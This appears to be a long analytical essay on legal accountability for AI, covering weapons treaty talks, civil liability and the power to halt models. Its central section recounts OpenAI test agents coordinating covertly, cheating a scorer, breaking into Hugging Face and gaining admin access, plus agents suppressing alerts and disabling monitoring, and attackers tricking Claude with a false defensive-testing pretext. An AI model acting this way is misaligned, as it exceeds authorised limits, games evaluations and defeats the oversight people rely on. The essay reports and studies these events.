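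UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. According to a separate Anews article, the committee wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the others. Patriot would probably fall under the restrictions, since it targets aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery that rewrote its own targeting criteria might count as unpredictable and be banned.

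In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. At the conference, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. That was not enough, because the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The United States and Russia were reportedly among those that opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

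Opponents of new rules argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to every weapon. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing whether it can tell soldiers from civilians is likely to break them. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a paper from a US Defense Department institute, adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque. AI systems can record the information they considered and the options they rejected, which gives investigators better evidence against a commander. If AI reduces civilian deaths, as the United States argues, a broad ban could lead to more deaths.

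Military competition also makes countries reluctant to bind themselves by treaty. Sparrow predicted that weapons that need human approval would be at a disadvantage against weapons that don't, so once one country had the faster kind, the others would have a strong incentive to follow. A country that expects its rivals to cheat or stay out of a treaty has reason not to join.

The claim that existing law is enough is weakest for adaptable weapons. The law judges commanders by what they knew or should have known, so they can more easily escape blame when nobody could have foreseen what the weapon would do. A detailed log would record what the weapon did, but it would not establish that the commander should have expected it. DKI APCSS itself says the ethical problem with AI weapons is that they are not predictable enough, which is close to the Red Cross's reason for wanting to ban some of them.

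Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had suggested the General Assembly as another forum for negotiations. It can act by majority vote, so the objectors could not block talks there, but a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took a similar route in the 1990s, after talks under the convention failed to produce a ban. They adopted their own treaty in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

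## The OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and it meant each agent to work alone on its own task. The agents broke in to look for answers to the test. Nobody had decided to attack the company, whereas with an autonomous weapon that picks its own target, somebody has at least decided to use force.

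### Ten weeks from the first note to the admission

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supply most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
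| 4 to 8 July | Overloaded an internal service, then resumed exchanging messages after the repair | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it |
| 13 to 19 July | Moved through OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it |
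| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert prompted OpenAI to investigate |

On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and the next day it said so publicly, ten weeks after the first note and ten days after the break-in. On 26 August it published a full report. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published an independent one the same day. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that some 700 had joined the attack.

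Hugging Face understood the attack faster than OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out. It used language models to detect the intrusion in its security data, and then to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. It says this took hours, where such work would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. But nothing in its logs showed who owned the agents. OpenAI could have found out from its own records, but nobody there was checking them.

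Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the intrusion. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team discovered the activity, and its August report describes the internal alert of 19 July. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been told. The difference matters because California's lawsuit is about the quality of OpenAI's monitoring.

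### How fast the agents really were

Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, most of which failed. Even if all of them fell within the two and a half days that California alleges, the agents averaged about five actions a minute. The 70,000 messages averaged about seven a minute over the week that the investigators studied. Two people at a time, spending 15 seconds on each item, could have kept up with either the actions or the messages. By comparison, Knight Capital's router made 1,500 trades a second.

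They would have had to know that the stream existed, and understanding it would have taken much longer than reading it, because the messages were fragments of many separate lines of work and the reasoning behind them was in far longer transcripts. Still, given the figures, it is hard to blame speed alone. OpenAI had software that could read its agents' reasoning and raise an alarm, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

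The agents' adaptability caused more of the damage than their speed did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers. OpenAI says this effort was wasted because its version of the scorer did not check for what the agents were trying to fake. Someone listing dangerous behaviour in advance would probably not have included agents working together for a week on a problem that did not exist.

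### Why hacking is a crime of intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Congress chose that word in 1986 to avoid punishing people who stumble into other people's files. The Act's offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a human who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime, but that the question is more complex when an agent acts.

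The staff who ran the test intended the agents to attack software, but only the software in the test. No evidence has emerged that anyone wanted them to access Hugging Face's systems.

One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity unethical. If a person had written the first note, a prosecutor would use it as evidence of a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that such a note cannot show an AI system's guilt, because the law treats the system as software or property. It is not a legal person, cannot "act" in the legal sense, and has no mind that could be guilty.

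Krook illustrates the result with the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen and got encouraging replies. He was arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. A person who had sent those replies would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime, because English courts have treated very slight encouragement as enough. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable, and did not focus on the company that ran it.

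Most of Krook's paper is about agents that hire people to do physical tasks, but the first of his three scenarios fits the Hugging Face intrusion well. A user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it. The developer and the user can each say they did not foresee what the agent would do. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it can't point to a customer who misused its product or a supplier who misdescribed it. That makes the moral question simpler than in Krook's general case, but it doesn't establish that anyone intended the crime.

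A company can commit a crime through its staff, but this depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, according to a Mondaq article on AI agents and criminal intent. In 1987 an American appeals court let a jury combine what different bank employees knew. That approach would fit OpenAI's case, where one team saw warning signs in May that the leaders handling the July incident did not grasp. But combining employees' knowledge does not establish an intent that none of them had.

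Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and how this differs from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". In 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. Morris said he had not meant to do damage, but the appeals court held that this was no defence, because he had meant to get into computers he had no right to use. The difference is that Morris released his program on purpose. This difference is fairly narrow, since it did not matter to the courts that the program then behaved in a way he hadn't planned.

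### When people direct the attack

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a campaign in which intent would have been easy to establish under the same law. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company.

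People chose those targets and approved the main steps, so it makes no difference how little of the work they did themselves. Criminal law has long held that someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is guilty of it. If a courier has no idea what is in a parcel, for example, the courier is an "innocent agent" and the sender is guilty. The same reasoning works with Claude in the courier's place, but in the Hugging Face intrusion nobody was in the sender's place.

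An American executive order of June 2026 has the same gap. According to Perez, it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to get into a computer illegally. That wording fits the spies, though American prosecutors are unlikely ever to reach them, but it is a poor fit for a company whose AI escaped from a test.

### What a case built on carelessness would need

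Recklessness, in criminal law, usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. Criminal negligence is a gross failure to notice a risk that any reasonable person would have noticed. Neither is enough under the American hacking statute without intentional access. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, sees a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm online should be an offence.

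Ordinary civil negligence is easier to prove. A claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a loss it could have foreseen. Which losses a victim can recover is a separate question. Much of the evidence on whether OpenAI fell short comes from its own report. Staff saw unauthorised internet access in May, and the people running the July response did not understand its significance. The company restarted the tests three days after opening a security incident, and ran them without the protections it gives customers' agents. In later experiments, those protections cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

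OpenAI turned off refusals because the test was meant to measure the most that the models could do, and a model that refuses to hack scores badly on hacking. But this does not explain why nobody was monitoring, since a monitor can watch without interfering.

Foreseeability is where OpenAI's defence is strongest, and I think even there it is only half good.

 

The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in an environment that OpenAI had tested. But courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, and the exact way it happened matters much less. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* says that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this behaviour. California's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

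An Australian case could matter more than the old warnings. The complaint says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If so, this happened weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI missed the access, that would be further evidence of poor monitoring, but if it knew before restarting the tests in July, the restart would look reckless.

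Krook would deal with the missing intent by not requiring it in some cases. He proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risk, along with corporate governance duties. He would still require intent for users who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, but would hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. He considers punishing the AI itself impractical.

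A strict offence would easily have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would also punish a developer who had taken every precaution, and a company that disclosed an incident would in effect be confessing to a crime. OpenAI told California's investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News. A law that punished every such event would need a strong duty to report them, or companies would have even less reason to disclose them.

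### What the official inquiries have produced

No prosecutor has announced criminal charges. Most of the official response has come from consumer protection bodies or from bodies that can only ask questions.

Members of a US Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked him 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless". Senators from both parties sent separate queries. No findings have followed yet.

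The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants marketing material and documents about security incidents and safeguards. The request for marketing material hints at the legal theory. If a company told the public that its testing was safe and it wasn't, the FTC can act on that statement without showing that anybody intended a break-in. The FTC, too, has yet to publish a result.

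The states have moved faster. A coalition of 15 demanded answers in August, and Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. California sued on 16 November, claiming that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by misleading people about its safety and letting its agents into other people's systems. The state also claims that this kind of testing is a public nuisance, meaning that its harm to the community outweighs its social value. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face.

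California wants a judge to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He has a point about the other labs, since *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. But the fact that other labs share a problem is a weak defence to a claim that a company misdescribed its own precautions. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

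### OpenAI's remedies and the investigators' doubts

OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed large training runs and built more isolated test environments. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at or above a set capability level when that model is trained or tested with software tools. It is also training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible. This addresses one cause of the attack, since 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

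The most useful change may be the rule that staff must pause the activity when the monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Knight Capital had an off switch but no rule for using it. At the average pace of the July attack, the agents could take about 150 actions in half an hour, most of which would fail. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases by itself, which raises the question of who should have the power to stop a system.

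The rule works only if the monitor raises an alert. OpenAI improved its monitor using the behaviour it had found in this incident, so the claim that the current version would have caught the July attack is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

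Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the independent investigators, doubts that better containment can work for long, calling it a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they are still set on cheating, will look for new holes in their containment. She wants uniformly enforced minimum standards for training models that do not try to cheat. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will not try to cheat, so developers will have to rely heavily on containment in the meantime.

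The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had set, although the first signs dated from May. They had to rely on AI agents to get through the material, one of which had taken part in the attack. Cotra said they did not believe that agent had deceived them but could not confirm this.

METR has since documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to lead or review the inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. Such access seems far off, since California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts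 and a few dozen redacted messages.

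## Who pays for the losses an AI agent causes

A civil court can order someone to pay for a loss without finding anyone guilty of a crime. When software caused the loss, the court first has to decide whose act it was. One company has argued, in effect, that the act was the software's own.

### The airline and its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page linked from that reply stated that the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt spent about $1,630 on two flights and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

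In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, for which the airline is responsible, and ordered Air Canada to pay $812, including interest and fees.

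Rivers treated the claim as one of negligence, so Air Canada was not automatically liable for the chatbot's mistake. Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, and that relying on it was reasonable. But Rivers needed little evidence of carelessness. Air Canada had not explained how the chatbot worked, and could not say why customers should check one part of its website against another.

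The ruling is a weak precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline sent an employee to argue the case and did not produce the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might do better. Since January 2026, California law has barred the same excuse, so a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

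### Contracts that no person reviewed

American law attributed a program's acts to its user long before chatbots. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A federal law of 2000 has a similar rule, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If a shop's software reorders flour from a supplier's software overnight, the shop owes the money.

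The 1999 act's drafters assumed that programs would do only what their instructions allowed. They added in their commentary that programs might one day learn from experience, and left courts to interpret the rule accordingly. The act lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program cancel the transaction in some circumstances, but it has no similar protection for a firm whose own agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100. That firm would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which mostly helps when the other side knew or should have known of the error.

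In 2020, Singapore's highest court considered what "knowing" means when programs make the trades on both sides. After a fault on the Quoine currency exchange, a trading firm's software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court held that Quoine broke its contract by reversing the trades. Most of the judges looked at what the firm's programmer knew when he wrote the software, and found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake. This approach works for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but the programmer's knowledge is a much poorer guide when an agent works out its own prices.

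### What the new EU directive covers

These rules settle whose act it was but do not compensate people injured by a program. Since 1985 the EU has held manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, meaning they must pay whether or not they were careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) resolves this by classifying software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treating AI developers as manufacturers of their systems. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Free software supplied non-commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

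A claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. EU lawmakers treat a learning machine's unpredictability as a risk the manufacturer took by selling the machine, whereas Matthias thought this unpredictability took responsibility away from the manufacturer.

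Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software, or from missing safety updates, within their control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a developer that runs its model on its own servers will usually have it. A customer who substantially modifies an agent independently and then supplies it or puts it into service becomes a manufacturer.

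A developer's best remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. EU countries may remove this defence for some products. In a case about an agent, the developer would probably describe the defect narrowly, as an unusual sequence of steps that led to a deletion and that no test had revealed. The claimant would describe it as a tendency to take destructive shortcuts, which developers already test for. The outcome may depend on which description the court accepts.

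Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, and the foreseeable use of a machine includes what people do when they lose concentration. By analogy, a developer could not easily defend itself by showing that the user clicked "approve" on the sixtieth prompt of the day, although the user's own carelessness can reduce the compensation.

A court must presume that a product was defective in four situations:

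- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to hand over.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example because it lacks legally required logs.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.
- Proving the defect would be excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

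In the last situation, the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

### What the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim, and only for losses from death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for professional purposes is not covered, and the preamble also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner uses it privately too. Privacy violations, discrimination and pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damage, do not by themselves give rise to a claim, so Moffatt could not have used the directive to recover the price of a ticket.

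The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped businesses as well as individuals by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, though claimants would still have had to prove the fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) treats the withdrawal as part of a wider regulatory retreat. Claims outside the product directive still depend on each country's own law of contract and fault.

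### Why an agent is harder to sue over than a clerk

American courts make employers pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule does not fit software, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, classes programs as tools of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. A tool cannot be careless, so there is no employee's fault to pass on to the firm.

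A firm gains a legal advantage when it replaces a clerk with an agent. If a clerk carelessly deletes a client's records, the client has to show only that the clerk was careless, but if an agent deletes them, the client must show that somebody at the firm was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising it.

The client can look for that carelessness in decisions made before the deletion, such as what the agent could access and whether to keep a separate backup. Medsker and Virmani similarly trace the deletion of a live database to the person who set the permissions, the people who designed the training and the person who authorised the deployment. The firm can reply that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behaviour, but accidental deletion is hard to call an unforeseeable kind of harm after a widely reported accident such as the one at PocketOS.

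### Whether a software vendor can be the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at firms that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, arguing in *Mobley v. Workday* that the company itself was the employers' "agent". American discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

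In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue the claim that Workday's software disproportionately rejected protected groups. She reasoned that the software was recommending some applicants and rejecting others, not merely applying employers' criteria by rote. Before ruling, she had asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that screened out graduates of historically black colleges, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. If vendors were exempt and the employer did not know what the software did, there might be nobody to sue for intentional discrimination.

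Control is the difficult requirement, because an agent in law acts subject to the control of the person it serves, and an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, even if employers rarely use it. They can end the contract, reconfigure or switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual recommendations. Workday itself says that its customers "maintain full control" of hiring (The Spokesman-Review, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*). That statement helps the company deny making the decisions, but it also gives Mobley the element of agency that would be hardest to prove.

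Workday has lost most of the rulings since. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants join a nationwide age-discrimination claim. In March 2026 she held that the federal age law protects job applicants from unintentional discrimination (HR Dive). In June she allowed claims under California law even from people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal (Morse, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*, 2026). No appeals court has yet reviewed the agency theory.

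The dispute in late 2026 was over whether applicants can sue as a group. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers summarise the applicants' evidence, which includes a gap of more than 18 standard deviations between Black applicants' actual and expected rejections. Chance is an implausible explanation for that gap, but the gap could still be small. With a million applicants in each of two groups and about half of them rejected, 18 standard deviations would be a difference of about 1.3 percentage points. The applicants also point to rejections at night and at weekends as a sign that no person reviewed their applications.

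On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the class action and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that its customers configure three separate features differently, so no single answer fits everyone. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that Lin is due to hear the arguments in March 2027.

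### One deletion under each set of rules

Suppose a mail-order bakery hires a small IT contractor to remove duplicates from its customer database. The contractor uses an AI agent made by a large developer and gives it the bakery's password. The agent decides to rebuild the database, and in six seconds it erases 4,000 customer records and the only backup. Restoring them costs $30,000, and the bakery loses $50,000 in orders.

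The bakery's best claim, in Europe or the United States, is against the contractor for breach of contract. The bakery would have to show that a competent contractor would have restricted the password or made another backup first. It would recover only part of its loss if the contract caps the contractor's liability, and nothing if the contractor has no money or insurance. *Moffatt* would not be binding, but the bakery could use its reasoning against a contractor who blamed the agent. A misrepresentation claim would also require a false statement, such as the agent telling the bakery that a second backup existed.

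The rules on electronic contracts could also prevent the contractor from recovering the $80,000 from a database host. If the agent had accepted the host's terms, the contractor might be bound by a limit on the host's liability that no person had read.

A claim against the developer is much harder. The EU directive does not cover the bakery's losses because the bakery is a company, its records are professional data and its lost orders are pure economic loss. If the owner traded under her own name, she could claim as an individual, but the directive would still exclude both losses. In the United States, the bakery has no contract with the developer to sue under, and courts generally do not allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial losses. The bakery could argue that its records were property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. *Mobley* does not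 help either, because its theory depends on the wording of discrimination statutes.

Now suppose the contractor was tidying a private person's laptop, and the agent erased her family photographs.

| Claim | Bakery | Private person |
|---|---|---|
| Against the contractor, for breach of contract | Possible, up to any cap on liability | Possible, and EU consumer law limits the use of caps |
| Against the developer, under the EU directive | Fails | Possible without proving carelessness |
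| Against the developer, in US negligence or product liability | Usually fails as a purely financial loss | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether data is property |

Under the directive, she would have to prove that she lost the photographs and that a defect in the agent caused the loss, though a court might presume the defect if the technology was too complex for her to prove it. The contractor's careless handling of the password would not reduce the compensation the developer owed her. If she could download the photographs again free of charge, she might have no loss to claim for. Otherwise she could recover the cost of restoring them, while payment for their sentimental value would depend on national law. Even a successful claim might be worth less than a lawyer's fee. She could not claim for any invoices from her freelance work that were in the deleted folder.

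### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The directive puts strict liability on the developer, for good reasons. The developer can change the agent for every customer at once and can see failures across all of them. Victims don't have to work out what happened inside a system that only the developer understands, and the developer can spread the cost through its prices. A firm that uses the agent can't do most of this. SCL's *AI Challenges and the Law* (2018) warns that the firm might have to compensate a customer and then be unable to prove its own claim against the supplier, because nobody can explain the AI's reasoning in court.

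The deployer, however, decides which passwords the agent gets and whether a backup exists. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 firms use an agent, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $80,000 of data, so their expected losses total $800,000 a year. If a separate backup costs each firm $100 and prevents nine tenths of its losses, the firms together spend $100,000 to save $720,000. If the developer could halve the losses by spending $200,000 on a confirmation step, that would be worth doing without the backups, but with them it would save only $40,000. If the developer paid for every loss, the firms would have less reason to buy backups.

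The figures are invented, and they hold only if the loss can be reversed. A backup doesn't help someone whose medical file an agent has published or whose savings it has sent to a stranger. Limits on what the agent will do are more useful against these harms, and the developer is often better placed to build them.

I think the case for making the deployer strictly liable to outsiders is strongest where the agent does work that an employee used to do. The victim would then be no worse off than if a careless employee had made the mistake. If the agent was defective, the deployer could recover the loss from the developer, but only if the developer's standard terms allow it. A small deployer might go bankrupt before paying its victims, so it may make sense to let them claim against the developer too. The directive already lets victims claim against each manufacturer when several are liable, but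 a deployer that merely uses an agent does not count as a manufacturer.

Any such rule would have to define which mistakes count. According to SCL's article, a court usually asks whether relying on the AI was reasonable in the particular case, so a defendant gains little from showing that the system makes fewer mistakes than people on average. Under strict liability, a deployer that replaced its staff with an agent that makes half as many mistakes would still pay for every remaining one. That seems fair, since the deployer would also save money on the mistakes that no longer happen.

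### Insurers are limiting their exposure

Making a small firm liable helps victims only if the firm can pay, which usually requires insurance. The contractor's general liability policy would probably not cover the bakery's loss, because standard American policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property. Insurance for professional mistakes might cover the loss, unless the policy excludes AI.

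Such exclusions are becoming easier to add. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's proposed wording covered almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

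Insurers worry especially about many claims arriving together. If the 1,000 firms above lost their data independently, an insurer covering them all would expect about 10 claims a year and would see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. Suppose instead that the only danger were a faulty update with a 1 per cent chance each year of wiping every firm's data at once. The average would still be 10 claims a year, but a bad year would bring 1,000 claims, costing $80 million, compared with $1.6 million for 20 claims. Many firms rely on the same few models, so simultaneous losses are a realistic concern.

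Some insurers sell specialised cover instead. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent, the policy could cover the resulting claims. It would not necessarily cover a single wrong answer like the one Moffatt received, or one disastrous deletion by an agent that otherwise performed as expected. An insurer that did cover deletions could require a separate backup and a restricted password, as fire insurers require sprinklers.

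## The legal power to stop a running AI system

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models from all its customers, although nobody had shown that either model had caused a loss. Courts and insurers mostly deal with harm after it has happened, while a power to stop a system is meant to prevent harm or cut it short. American law does not clearly give anyone that power over AI.

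### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Software in front of it sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government letter on 12 June told the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models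 off for everyone and kept its other models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, reports that the government was reacting to a demonstration of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in taking this position. Outsiders cannot test either account because the government published neither the directive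 nor its legal basis.

The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the demonstrated method. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Around the same time, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It protested but complied under voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the Anthropic directive did not specify who may halt a model, and it explicitly did not authorise mandatory approval before release. The government had relied on trade law to get the withdrawal, but only on a request to get the delay. Neither method made clear what evidence would justify a stop or how a company could contest one.

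### Why an AI agent is harder to stop than an escalator

Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" misleads lawmakers because it makes stopping an AI system sound like an engineering problem. He divides the problem into four questions about what can be interrupted, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. In June, only the first had a clear answer, since Anthropic could cut off access. The company and the government disagreed about who should decide, whether one bypass was enough evidence, and whose assessment of the model should prevail.

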